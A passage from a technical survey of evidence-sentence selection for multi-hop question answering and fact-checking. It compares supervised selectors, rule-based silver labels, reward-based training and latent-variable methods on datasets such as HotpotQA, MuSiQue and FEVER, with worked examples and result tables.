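Despite this, Groeneveld and colleagues found that independent scoring works very well on HotpotQA. Their selector placed all the gold sentences in its top five for 90% of questions. One reason is that it uses the whole paragraph as context when scoring each sentence. Sentence 2, in the same paragraph as sentence 1, provides the missing information that Malfunkshun's singer later joined Mother Love Bone. With a small version of BERT, adding the paragraph raised the F1 for supporting facts from 74.45 to 83.15.

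Groeneveld and colleagues also ran a version of the selector a second time, with the reader's answer added to the question. This raised F1 from 85.35 to 86.97, though the improvement depends on the answer being right. The second run found exactly the gold set for 65.9% of questions when the answer was correct and 50.9% when it was wrong.

A relevant paragraph does not always contain its link to the question. *Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) discusses a HotpotQA question about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film "Kiss and Tell". The film's paragraph names the actress as Shirley Temple. Her own paragraph lists her diplomatic posts but mentions neither the film nor the character. An independent selector may still choose it, because there are only nine other paragraphs and few of them are likely to describe someone with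 a government job. Finding it among five million paragraphs would be much harder.

#### Linking sentences in a graph

Tu and colleagues built these links into the model. Their system first chooses two of the ten paragraphs, using a selector in which the representation of each paragraph can draw on the others. It then treats every sentence in those two paragraphs as a node in a graph and connects two sentences if:

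- they come from the same paragraph;
- they come from different paragraphs and each contains a name or noun phrase from the question;
- they come from different paragraphs and share a name or noun phrase.

Each node repeatedly updates its representation using those of its neighbours, and a classifier then gives each sentence a probability. In the "Kiss and Tell" example, the shared name can connect the film's opening sentence to the opening sentence about Temple. A same-paragraph link then connects that sentence to the one about her diplomatic career, which refers to her only as "she".

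Removing the graph lowered joint F1 only slightly, from 66.45 to 65.53. Letting paragraphs influence each other in the first stage had a much larger effect, raising joint F1 from 59.33 to 65.00 and the share of questions with both gold paragraphs selected from 70.65% to 87.07%. Most of the benefit of comparing candidates with each other therefore came before the system processed individual sentences.

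#### Choosing evidence step by step

Another approach is to choose one piece of evidence, add it to the question, and score the remaining candidates again. Once the input includes the Obama sentence, the sentence about Hawaii is plainly relevant.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, train a selector to choose whole passages one at a time. At each step, it scores every remaining passage together with the question and the passages already chosen, and it stops when the best score falls below a threshold. The training loss sums the binary cross-entropy from all the steps, so the model learns to select the whole sequence and not just the first passage. To limit the damage from an early mistake, the selector can keep the two best sequences at each step instead of one.

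The results on HotpotQA and MuSiQue are very different. These figures give the share of questions for which a selector chose exactly the gold passages:

| Passage selector | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage scored independently | 93.06 | 30.37 |
| Step by step, one chain | 97.29 | 77.37 |
| Step by step, two chains | 97.52 | 79.31 |

Scoring passages independently leaves little room for improvement on HotpotQA but fails on most MuSiQue questions. MuSiQue is also harder because it has twice as many passages per question, and the number of gold passages varies from two to four. Zhang and colleagues also used a newer language model than BERT, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the step-by-step method. Even so, the contrast fits Groeneveld and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval in HotpotQA "is not itself a multi-hop problem". *Beyond One-Shot Expansion* (2026) provides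 similar evidence. Its retrieval system searches in rounds, using the evidence found so far, and removing the later rounds most reduced its recovery of complete sets of passages on MuSiQue.

Wang and colleagues apply the idea to sentences. In one of their examples, the question is who helped a recently abdicated queen in the escape that sparked the Marian civil war. The system first selects a sentence about Mary, Queen of Scots, escaping from Loch Leven Castle. It then writes a simpler question about where she escaped from, answers it, and adds the question and answer to the input. This helps it find a sentence about the castle that contains the final answer, her gaoler's family.

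Training supplies the correct sentence at every earlier step, but in use the system has to build on its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore added some wrongly selected sentences to the training data. Without them, exact match on supporting facts fell from 64.27 to 63.10. The whole step-by-step method improved on a comparable one-step system by only 0.2 points of supporting-fact F1 and 1.5 points of exact match, as one would expect if few HotpotQA questions require step-by-step selection.

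### The best supervised results

On HotpotQA's distractor setting, supervised selectors improved quickly and then levelled off. The table gives each system's best result:

| System | Test or development set | Supporting-fact exact match | Supporting-fact F1 | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2018 | Test | 22.24 | 66.62 | 58.99 |
| Tu and colleagues, 2019 | Test | 61.53 | 86.86 | 79.62 |
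| Groeneveld and colleagues, 2020 | Development | 60.72 | 86.97 | 81.21 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Test | 62.99 | 87.85 | 82.42 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Test | 66.25 | 90.09 | 85.04 |
| Barati and colleagues, 2025 | Development | 65.93 | 89.63 | 89.01 |

Supporting-fact F1 jumped with the arrival of pretrained language models such as BERT, but it has risen by only about three points since 2019. Barati and colleagues' selector is a language model that writes out the titles and sentence numbers of the evidence instead of giving each sentence a probability. It is far larger than the earlier selectors but no better at matching the gold sentences. Its reported score may also be slightly inflated, because Barati and colleagues chose their best configuration on the same development set they used to report results.

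The system finds the right paragraphs almost every time, with a paragraph F1 of 98.24. Giving the sentence selector the correct paragraphs raised exact match only to 66.01. Nearly all the remaining errors therefore come from selecting sentences within the right paragraphs, and annotators also disagree about which sentences to select.

The selectors score nearly as well as people, which suggests that they are close to the limit of what the labels can measure. Barati and colleagues' system gets both the answer and the evidence exactly right for 51.73% of questions, compared with 52.30% for Yang and colleagues' crowd workers. Its joint F1 is 79.70, compared with 82.55 for the crowd workers. The human figures come from a smaller sample and a more generous scoring rule, so the two are not strictly comparable. A reader newer than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, would probably give more correct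 answers, but a newer selector is unlikely to match the marked sentences much more closely.

MuSiQue shows a similar picture for passages. Zhang and colleagues reached an F1 of 91.4 on its test set, against 93.9 for people.

Scores are much lower when the system also has to find the paragraphs. Groeneveld and colleagues' F1 for supporting facts dropped from 86.97 to 72.95 in the full-wiki setting. Zhang and colleagues used their selector to reorder the results of an existing full-wiki search system. The selector put both gold passages first for 82.2% of questions. No reordering could have exceeded 85.6%, because the search had missed at least one gold passage for the other questions.

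Working across languages is harder still. On *XHotpotQA* (2026), a version of HotpotQA that requires combining facts across languages, the best pipeline has an answer F1 of 51.62 and a joint F1 of 40.49. Some of the gap between the two scores may come from valid chains of evidence that annotators did not record. *XHotpotQA* proposes that future versions accept these chains after review, while keeping the original labels so that scores remain comparable.

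## How can evidence labels be made by rule?

Many datasets include answers but no evidence labels. A program can create silver labels for them by applying a rule to each training question and its known answer. Once the rule is written, labeling more examples takes almost no extra work, but the quality of the labels depends on how well the rule captures what makes a sentence evidence.

### Searching for the answer

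The rule of marking every sentence that contains the answer finds very little of the evidence for a HotpotQA question that Zhao and colleagues discuss. The question asks on what date the second season premiered of the television series in which Emily Beecham has her best-known role. In shortened form, the two relevant paragraphs read:

1. Emily Beecham is an English-American actress.
2. She is best known for a role in the AMC television series "Into the Badlands".
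3. She won a Best Actress award at a London film festival in 2011.
4. "Into the Badlands" is a television series that premiered on AMC in November 2015.
5. The series is about a warrior and a young boy on a dangerous journey.
6. AMC renewed the show for a second season, which premiered on March 19, 2017.
7. In April 2017, AMC renewed the series for a third season.

The gold evidence is sentences 1, 2, 4 and 6. Sentence 2 refers to Beecham only as "she" and sentence 6 refers to the series only as "the show", so a reader needs sentences 1 and 4 to identify them. Searching for "March 19, 2017" finds only sentence 6, which gives a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. A selector trained on this label would learn to reject the three bridge sentences (1, 2 and 4) because they are labelled as negatives.

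The rule can also mark sentences that are not evidence. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) gives the example of a passage that contains the correct answer, "seven", but is unrelated to the question. Short numbers and common names are especially likely to cause such matches.

In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens on MuSiQue, for whole passages rather than sentences. They broke questions into 6,404 steps and searched the passages retrieved for each step for its answer. The answer appeared in 59.8% of cases, but a language model judged that the passages answered the question in only 49.1%. Their figures imply that about a quarter of the matches were false. The true share may be slightly lower, because the language model was stricter than the people who checked a sample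 of its judgments.

Answer matching doesn't work for yes/no questions or FEVER verdicts, because their answers are not phrases that can be searched for in the text. *EFFCOMP* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) used answer matching to train a selector on HotpotQA and had to leave yes/no questions out of that stage. The same problem affects most exam questions. *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) used RACE, a dataset of English exams for school students in China, in which 87% of questions have a correct option that is not a phrase from the passage.

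### Covering the words of the question and answer

If the exact answer is missing, a rule can look for sentences that share words with the question or the answer. *RELOOP* (2025), a question-answering system, first searches for the answer and, if it finds too few matches, adds the pieces of text that share the most words with the question. Its training procedure can give these less certain labels a lower weight.

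Wang and colleagues score sentences as a set, so that the chosen sentences complement each other. Each word *i* has a value *v*ᵢ, which is 1 if the word appears in the correct answer, 0.1 if it appears only in the question, and 0 otherwise. The program chooses at most L sentences to maximize

Σ *v*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if at least one chosen sentence contains word *i*, and 0 if none does. Repeating a word therefore earns nothing. L was 5 for MultiRC and 3 for RACE and DREAM, a dataset of questions about dialogues.

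For the Emily Beecham question, the values are as follows, leaving out small words such as "is" and "for":

| Sentence | Answer words | Question words | Value on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Emily, Beecham | 0.2 |
| 2 | – | best, known, role, television, series | 0.5 |
| 3 | – | best | 0.1 |
| 4 | – | television, series, premiered | 0.3 |
| 5 | – | series | 0.1 |
| 6 | March, 19, 2017 | second, season, premiered | 3.3 |
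| 7 | 2017 | series, season | 1.2 |

The rule labels sentences 1, 2 and 6, which together reach the maximum total value of 4.0. The three sentences with the highest individual values are 6, 7 and 2, but their total is only 3.8 because sentences 2 and 6 already contain "2017", "season" and "series", so sentence 7 adds nothing. Replacing it with sentence 1 adds "Emily" and "Beecham". The resulting labels have a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. The rule leaves out sentence 4 because the chosen sentences already cover all its valuable words, although a reader needs it to know which show sentence 6 is about.

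Word coverage works poorly when the answer paraphrases the text or depends on the whole passage. For example, one RACE question asks what "figure out" means, which mainly tests vocabulary, and the correct option does not appear in the passage. Other questions ask for the best title, which depends on the whole passage. When two people marked evidence for 500 RACE questions, at least one of them left the evidence blank for 10.8%.

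Refuted claims are another weak point, because matching the words in a false claim does not necessarily find the fact that contradicts it. For example, Colin Firth's birthday refutes the FEVER claim "Colin Firth is a Gemini", but a sentence about one of his films covers "Colin" and "Firth" just as well as the sentence giving his birthday, so the rule does not favor the birthday sentence. Exam questions that ask which statement is *not* true have a similar problem, because the correct option is a false statement and the best evidence may be the sentences that support the other options.

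### Following names from the question to the answer

Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, use links between sentences to find the bridge sentences that answer matching misses:

1. A program finds the named entities in each sentence, such as people, places and organizations.
2. It links two sentences if they share an entity or come from the same paragraph.
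3. It starts from the question and searches for every chain of linked sentences that leads to the answer.
4. It labels either the shortest chain or the one whose wording overlaps most with the question.

The program uses the entities and the answer only to create the labels. The selector trained on those labels works from the plain text. These links resemble the ones Tu and colleagues built into their supervised selector, but here they replace the human labels.

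Suppose the program recognizes "Emily Beecham", "Into the Badlands" and "AMC" as entities. The question links to sentence 1 because both mention Beecham, and sentence 1 links to sentence 2 because they are in the same paragraph. Sentence 2 links directly to sentence 6 because both mention AMC. The shortest chain is 1, 2, 6, which again omits sentence 4.

The AMC link is poor because a network broadcasts many series. Chen and colleagues expected this problem with common entities such as "United States" and ignored any entity that appeared more than five times. If the other paragraphs mentioned AMC often enough to exceed that limit, the chain would have to go through the title "Into the Badlands" and would be 1, 2, 4, 6, which is the gold set.

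| Rule | Sentences labelled | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 6 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Three highest individual word values | 2, 6, 7 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Best word coverage by three sentences | 1, 2, 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Shortest chain, AMC included | 1, 2, 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Shortest chain, AMC ignored | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

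These scores overstate how well the rules work, because the example leaves out HotpotQA's eight irrelevant paragraphs, from which a rule could also select wrong sentences. Over the whole development set, the shortest chains reached the answer for 93.6% of questions but contained 1.6 sentences on average, compared with 2.4 in the gold labels. Choosing chains by their overlap with the question raised the average to 1.9 sentences and the F1 against gold labels from 58.5 to 63.9.

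People could often answer questions from the shorter evidence. Chen and colleagues asked three crowd workers to answer each of 50 questions from different sets of sentences, and kept the answer closest to the correct one. The worker who gave it was "quite confident" for 34 questions with the shortest chains and 33 with the gold sentences. But confidence doesn't prove that the evidence is complete. Someone who saw only sentence 6 could confidently answer "March 19, 2017" without checking that Beecham appeared in the series.

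Entity chains suit questions in which one fact leads to another, but Zhao and colleagues point out that they don't fit other kinds of multi-hop question. For instance, a reader comparing the Laleli Mosque with the Esma Sultan Mansion needs a fact about each building, and no chain has to connect them. If the answer is "yes" or "no", the search also has no sentence to end at.

### Using the links in fact-checking articles

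A program can label evidence in fact-checking articles without using an answer string. Journalists link to the reports, transcripts and data that support their statements, so the program can treat the sentences containing these links as evidence. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, used this rule to build PrimeFacts, a dataset based on 13,106 articles from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. They removed sentences that stated the verdict and kept a link only if the journalist had also listed its source at the end of the article, which left 49,718 links, about four per article.

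The rule works equally well for true and false claims, because journalists also cite sources when they refute a claim. But it only works for claims that someone has already investigated and written an article about. The links also don't show whether a sentence supports the claim, refutes it or provides background.

Sahitaj and colleagues tested these labels indirectly, by giving the linked sentences to six language models and asking for a verdict. They did not train a selector on the labels or compare them with gold ones. With two possible verdicts, the models scored between 0.57 and 0.68 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Always giving the more common verdict would have scored 0.39, so the linked sentences contain useful information.

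They also miss a lot of evidence. When the same models extracted evidence from the whole article, using no more statements than there were linked sentences, the scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.81. On average, only about a quarter of the sources behind these statements overlapped with the linked evidence.

Part of the improvement came from rewording the linked sentences, since one such as "He took office in 2019" is hard to use outside the article. When a language model rewrote them to make sense alone, the score of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.68 to 0.74. Extracting statements from the whole article raised it to 0.81. This further gain of 0.07 may overstate how much evidence the links miss, because a model reading the whole article can also pick up the journalist's argument, even with the explicit verdict removed.

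A journalist may not add a link to a well-known fact or a crucial inference. The dataset also lists evidence sentences separately, without recording when two of them prove something only together. A selector trained on these labels could learn to recognize sentences that cite sources but still miss a step in the argument.

### Revising the labels during training

Because any rule mislabels some sentences, Wang and colleagues allow training to override their word-coverage labels. Their selector is a version of GPT, the language model that OpenAI released in 2018. It processes one sentence at a time, along with the question and all the answer options, but isn't given the correct answer. It assigns each sentence in the passage a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The simpler version of the method trains these probabilities to match the silver labels.

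The fuller version uses a framework that Wang and Poon (2018), in *Deep Probabilistic Logic*, developed for learning from imperfect labels. It treats the true labels as unknown and combines several clues about them. Besides the word-coverage labels, Wang and colleagues used clues such as these:

- Evidence for a "when" question should contain a time expression, and evidence for a "who" question should mention a person.
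- An evidence sentence should be between 5 and 40 tokens long.
- Neighbouring sentences tend to have the same label.
- Evidence sentences for one question should lie within eight sentences of each other.
- A sentence is more likely to be evidence if an existing reader picks the correct option from it, alone or with its neighbours.

The framework turns each clue into a formula with a weight. If X stands for the sentences and questions, Y for the unknown labels and K for the clues, then

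P(K, Y | X) ∝ ∏ᵥ exp(*w*ᵥ*f*ᵥ(X, Y)) × ∏ᵢ Ψ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

Here *f*ᵥ indicates whether the labels fit clue *v*, *w*ᵥ is the clue's weight, and Ψ is the selector's prediction for each sentence. Suppose the selector gives a sentence a probability of 0.40, which is odds of 2 to 3. A clue in the sentence's favour with a weight of 0.7 multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2. The odds become 4 to 3, so the probability rises to 0.57.

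Training repeats three steps. The program estimates the labels from the clues and the selector's current predictions, trains the selector on those estimates, and adjusts the clues' weights to fit the same estimates. A clue that often conflicts with the others can lose influence, and a sentence that the coverage rule missed can gain a high probability. After training, the program keeps only the selector.

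The clues reflect the kind of text Wang and colleagues designed them for. Of the 500 RACE questions with human-marked evidence, 65.2% had at least two evidence sentences, and 70.9% of those had at least one neighbouring pair, which supports the assumption about neighbours. The eight-sentence limit is reasonable for a single passage but would be harmful on HotpotQA, where the two relevant paragraphs may be far apart.

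The method is distantly supervised but also partly weakly supervised, because the clue based on a reader's answers depends on whether a sentence leads to the correct output.

### How rule labels compare with gold labels

Wang and colleagues tested their selectors by passing the chosen sentences to a reader, also based on GPT. MultiRC allows the clearest comparison because it has gold labels. In the table, exact match requires the reader to judge every option for a question correctly:

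| Text given to the reader | F1, averaged over questions | F1, all options pooled | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 68.7 | 66.7 | 11.0 |
| Five random sentences | 65.3 | 63.1 | 7.2 |
| Five sentences, selector trained on rule labels | 70.2 | 68.6 | 12.7 |
| Five sentences, selector trained on revised labels | 70.5 | 67.8 | 13.3 |
| Five sentences, selector trained on gold labels | 72.3 | 70.1 | 19.2 |
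| The gold sentences themselves | 78.1 | 74.0 | 28.6 |

On the first measure, rule labels do fairly well, giving 1.5 of the 3.6 points that the reader gained from a selector trained on gold labels. They do less well on exact match, giving 1.7 of 8.2 points. Even the gold-trained selector falls far below the gold sentences, so better labels would solve only part of the problem.

Revising the labels had a small and uneven effect. On MultiRC it improved two measures and lowered the third. On RACE it raised test accuracy from 58.0 to 58.9 but lowered development accuracy from 59.1 to 58.8. It helped more consistently on DREAM, where test accuracy rose from 56.3 to 57.7. Most of the benefit came from the coverage rule, which is much simpler to build.

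Whether selecting sentences beat using the full text on RACE depends on the baseline. When Wang and colleagues ran the reader on the full text, it scored 56.8, two points below their best selector. The model's developers had reported 59.0, slightly above that selector. Keeping the whole passage and marking the selected sentences gave 59.8, probably because some questions need more than three sentences.

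#### Matching what people chose

On MultiRC, the selector trained with revised labels matched human evidence better than the rule labels did, with an F1 of 60.8 against 53.0. A selector can improve on its training labels because random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. The other clues may also have helped, but it is unclear how much because Wang and colleagues did not report the same comparison for a selector trained on the unrevised labels.

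The result was the opposite on RACE, where the rule labels had an F1 of 59.9 and the selector had 57.5. The rule had a large advantage because it used the correct option to find its sentences, whereas the selector had to consider all the options. For example, one question asks whom to call after losing some keys. The passage contains the notice "Found a set of keys. Please call Jane at 5019999", but the selector wrongly chose the sentence next to it, which gives the number 5016666 and matches one of the incorrect options. The coverage rule would favour the notice because it looks for the words of the correct answer.

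#### Labels that give away the answer

The same advantage makes rule labels a misleading test of the reader. When Wang and colleagues gave the reader the silver sentences for RACE, its accuracy was 72.8, compared with 58.9 when it used the trained selector's sentences. They call the higher figure an upper bound for their method and note that it is close to the 73.3 scored by crowd workers.

Part of that score comes from the hint that the selected sentences give about the answer. If the rule selects only the notice with Jane's number, the reader can pick the option containing that number without working out which notice concerns the keys. In a real test, the program cannot select sentences this way because it doesn't know the answer. The 72.8 is therefore a poor guide to how well the reader would do with good evidence selected without knowing the answer. The gold sentences for MultiRC are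 a better guide, although their annotators also knew the answers.

Using the correct answer to make labels does less harm during training. The selector's input includes all the options but doesn't mark the correct one, so the selector has to learn patterns that work for new questions. But it can't reproduce every choice that the rule made using the answer.

### Rewarding selections that lead to the right answer

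Word matching misses evidence that shares no words with the answer. A program can instead label text by its effect on a language model. *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023) includes a rule that scores text by how much it raises a model's probability of the correct output. If a model gives the correct verdict, "supported", a probability of 0.4 without a sentence and 0.8 with it, the sentence gets a positive score, even if it shares few words with the claim.

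This works for verdicts and yes/no answers as well as for phrases, but it requires far more computation than a text search. Scoring pieces of text separately can also miss multi-hop evidence. The Rodney King claim needs two sentences, and neither establishes it alone, so either may get a low score.

#### From answer matches to bridge sentences

Tungsununtham and colleagues judge whole selections of sentences in EffComp, a system that shortens retrieved documents before a language model reads them. A small model, trained in two phases, reads the question and all the candidate sentences together, then decides which sentences to keep.

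Phase I uses answer matching. For each HotpotQA question, the program retrieves 30 documents and labels every sentence that contains the answer as evidence. These labels train the selector to find likely answers, but they don't directly train it to keep bridge sentences.

Phase II uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For each question, the selector samples eight sets of sentences. Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, answers from each set. If τ is the share of the original text that the selector kept, the reward is

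- 0.95 + 0.05(1 − τ) if the answer is correct;
- −0.05(1 − τ) if it is wrong.

| Share of text kept | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Correct | 0.995 |
| 50% | Correct | 0.975 |
| 50% | Wrong | −0.025 |
| 10% | Wrong | −0.045 |

A correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Shorter selections get a higher reward when the answer is correct, and longer ones do when it is wrong. The program compares each reward with the average for its group of eight, so small differences in length matter when all eight answers are correct. If all eight are wrong, training favours keeping more text.

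After each round, the program saves the best successful selection so far for each question and trains the selector on it as a silver label. These labels come from the language model's answers, so this phase is closer to weak supervision than to the word-matching rules.

Tungsununtham and colleagues left out questions that the language model could answer without any text, since these would reward the selector for discarding everything. They also left out questions the model could not answer even when given all the candidate sentences. After these and other exclusions, 19,207 of the 90,447 HotpotQA training questions remained for Phase II, with another 1,000 for validation.

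#### What the two phases contribute

To see whether the selector kept the bridge sentences, Tungsununtham and colleagues measured its recall of HotpotQA's supporting facts:

| Training | Recall of supporting facts |
|---|---|
| Phase I only | 75.83% |
| Phase II only | 84.13% |
| Both phases | 91.09% |

The two phases clearly worked better together. Tungsununtham and colleagues conclude that Phase II helps recover bridge sentences, but their evidence for this is incomplete. They report recall for all supporting facts together, without separating bridge sentences from those containing the answer. They also count a fact as found if at least half its tokens survive. Most importantly, they don't report precision, and a selector can raise its recall by keeping more text.

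Another experiment suggests that this matters. Tungsununtham and colleagues replaced the answer-match labels in Phase I with labels based on HotpotQA's gold sentences, then ran Phase II as before:

| Labels used in Phase I | Phase II included? | Answer accuracy | Share of text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold sentences | No | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| Gold sentences | Yes | 88.6% | 83.3% |
| Answer matches | Yes | 91.6% | 75.6% |

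Answer matching led to more correct answers than the gold labels did, but its selector kept 24.4% of the text, compared with 16.7% for the gold-label selector. Some of its advantage probably came from the extra text. A person checking an answer would usually want the shorter selections that the gold labels gave. The accuracy figures are high because validation used only questions that Gemma could answer from the full set of candidates.

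How Phase II was trained also affected the results. Reinforcement learning alone removed the most text but took longer to reach good accuracy. Training only on the best saved selections gave higher accuracy but removed less text. Reinforcement learning followed by training on the saved selections reached high accuracy soonest. Results on two other datasets were similar, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, the results for the two single methods were reversed.

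On the HotpotQA test questions, EffComp reduced the text to about a fortieth of its original length and raised Gemma's accuracy from 34.6% to 36.3%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same selector, trained only on HotpotQA, cut the text to about a nineteenth, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 25.0%. A selector trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA itself did little better, at 25.4%.

The reward gives no credit for evidence that a person needs but the language model does not. Gemma could probably answer the Emily Beecham question from sentence 6 alone, because that sentence gives a premiere date for a second season. Adding the three bridge sentences would then slightly reduce the reward. In one of Tungsununtham and colleagues' examples, Gemma correctly names Charles Russell as the director of "The Mask", a film in which Ben Stein appeared. The selected text begins by listing the roles that "he" played and omits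 the earlier sentence that identifies "he" as Stein.

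## How can evidence be learned from verdicts and answers alone?

Without sentence labels, a weakly supervised selector has to learn from whether the reader's output is correct. The methods differ in how they search the possible sets of sentences and in how they stop the selector from keeping the whole text.

### Evidence as an unobserved choice

Let x be the question and its text, y the correct output, and z one possible choice of sentences. The selector gives each choice a probability, p(z | x). The reader, seeing only those sentences, gives the correct output a probability, p(y | z, x). The chance that the whole system produces the right output is then

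p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | z, x)

where the sum runs over every choice z. This sum is called the marginal likelihood, and z is a latent variable because the training data never show it. Training adjusts the selector and the reader to raise the logarithm of the sum.

Take the question about when the second season of Emily Beecham's series premiered, and suppose for simplicity that the selector considers only three choices:

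| Sentences chosen | Selector's probability | Reader's probability for "March 19, 2017" | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 and 6 (the gold evidence) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 42% |
| 6 only (contains the answer) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 56% |
| 5 only (the plot of the series) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2% |

Training moves the selector's probabilities towards the shares in the last column. Sentence 5 therefore loses nearly all its probability, although nobody labelled it as irrelevant. The gold evidence gains probability, but sentence 6 alone gains even more.

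This kind of training fails completely if the reader is equally likely to give the right answer whichever evidence it is given. Each choice's share then equals the probability the selector had already assigned it, so the selector learns nothing.

Real examples have far more than three choices. A HotpotQA question that comes with 41 sentences of text has 2⁴¹ possible sets of sentences, about 2.2 trillion, which is too many to run the reader on each one.

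### Sampling selections

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, dealt with the number of choices by sampling. They trained a selector and a reader together on beer reviews, whose authors had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. The selector gives every word a probability of being kept, and the reader predicts the rating from the kept words. The cost of a selection is

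(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped words)

The second term favours short selections and the third favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. Selecting the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as one phrase takes two switches, for a penalty of 6λ₁ + 4λ₁ = 10λ₁. Selecting six isolated words takes twelve switches, for a penalty of 30λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, one of the values they used, the penalties are 0.003 and 0.009. The larger penalty is about equal to the average squared error of their rating model on full reviews, so the penalties are large enough to influence what the selector keeps.

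For each review, the program samples a few selections, calculates the loss for each, and adjusts the selector so that selections with high loss become less likely. This minimizes the average loss over selections, which differs slightly from maximizing the marginal likelihood. For the three choices in the Beecham example, the negative log of the marginal likelihood is 0.84, whereas the average of the three log losses is 2.04, nearly all of it from sentence 5. Averaging penalizes a selector more heavily for any bad choice to which it still assigns high probability.

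About 1,000 reviews had labels showing which aspect each sentence discussed. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the better selector kept came from sentences on that topic, compared with 80.6% for a model that picked words by their attention weights. The figures for palate were 80.2% and 65.3%. The test is lenient because a selector can score well by picking just one word from the right sentence.

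The ratings alone were also not enough. People who like a beer's smell tend to like its appearance, so a sentence about smell helps predict the appearance rating. Lei and colleagues therefore had to build a separate training set for each aspect from reviews in which the ratings diverged.

### Keeping only what predicts the label

A penalty on length is hard to set, because the selector can reduce it by keeping almost nothing. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, replaced it with a target. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of an input that keeps what is useful for predicting the output and discards the rest. Here the compressed version is a subset of the sentences, and the training loss is

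E[−log p(y | z)] + β Σ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

The first term is the reader's average loss over sampled selections. In the second, pⱼ is the probability that the selector keeps sentence j, π is the share of sentences it should keep on average, and KL measures how far pⱼ is from π. If π is 0.2, a sentence with a probability of 0.2 adds nothing to the penalty, one with 0.05 adds 0.09, and one with 0.9 adds 1.15. Training therefore pushes a sentence's probability close to 1 only if keeping that sentence lowers the reader's loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

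The penalty doesn't directly measure how much information reaches the reader. A selector that gave every sentence a probability of exactly 0.2 would incur no penalty, even though a random fifth of the text would still get through. The evidence stays short because π is small.

Paranjape and colleagues found that Lei and colleagues' way of estimating the gradient was unstable. They instead used Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the selector's score for a sentence and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Since that number varies smoothly, the program can calculate how a small change in the selector would affect the reader's loss.

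They compared their objective with two length penalties, one of which applied only when the selection exceeded the target. Evidence F1 here counts words, not sentences:

| Penalty used in training | FEVER verdict F1 | FEVER evidence F1 | MultiRC answer F1 | MultiRC evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.7 | 60.1 | 20.8 |
| Length | 83.1 | 40.9 | 59.7 | 19.9 |
| Length above the target | 83.3 | 41.6 | 61.7 | 21.7 |
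| Information bottleneck | 84.7 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 24.9 |

The bottleneck did best throughout, though on FEVER it beat the better length penalty by only about one point. It was clearly better at keeping the target share of sentences. On MultiRC, where the target was 25%, it kept 26% and the length penalty kept 11%.

These results relied on human evidence labels as well as verdicts and answers, because Paranjape and colleagues tuned their models by how well the selections matched human evidence on the development set. They also suggest estimating π from human labels where these exist.

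### Reading candidates separately

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, avoided sampling by limiting the choices to single sentences. Their model, based on BERT, judges a claim once for each sentence in the document and once with no sentence at all. Each judgment i has a loss, lᵢ, which is low if the verdict is right, and a confidence, cᵢ, which is the model's score for the verdict it favours. The total loss is

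Σ wᵢlᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(cⱼ/τ)

The weights add up to 1, so the model cannot reduce the loss just by lowering its confidence in every sentence. The total loss is lowest when all the weight is on the sentence with the lowest individual loss. The temperature τ controls how quickly training settles on one sentence. With confidences of 3, 1 and 0, the weights are 84%, 11% and 4% if τ is 1, and 63%, 23% and 14% if τ is 2. After training, the model takes its verdict from the sentence with the highest confidence and presents that sentence as the evidence.

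This suits FEVER, where one sentence is usually enough to verify or refute a claim. For example, "Crawford married four times" is enough to verify the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. The model's verdicts were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90.2% for BERT when given the whole document.

Learning evidence from verdicts and answers alone works badly when sentences depend on each other. Glockner and colleagues also tried selecting pairs of sentences, but running BERT on every pair needed too much memory, so they encoded sentences separately and then combined the results. Without gold labels, the model chose a pair in no more than 1.3% of cases, even on MultiRC, where every question needs at least two sentences. They attributed this partly to the crude way they combined the encodings. Training on MultiRC was also unstable. The single-sentence model's evidence F1 averaged 21.4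 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15.1.

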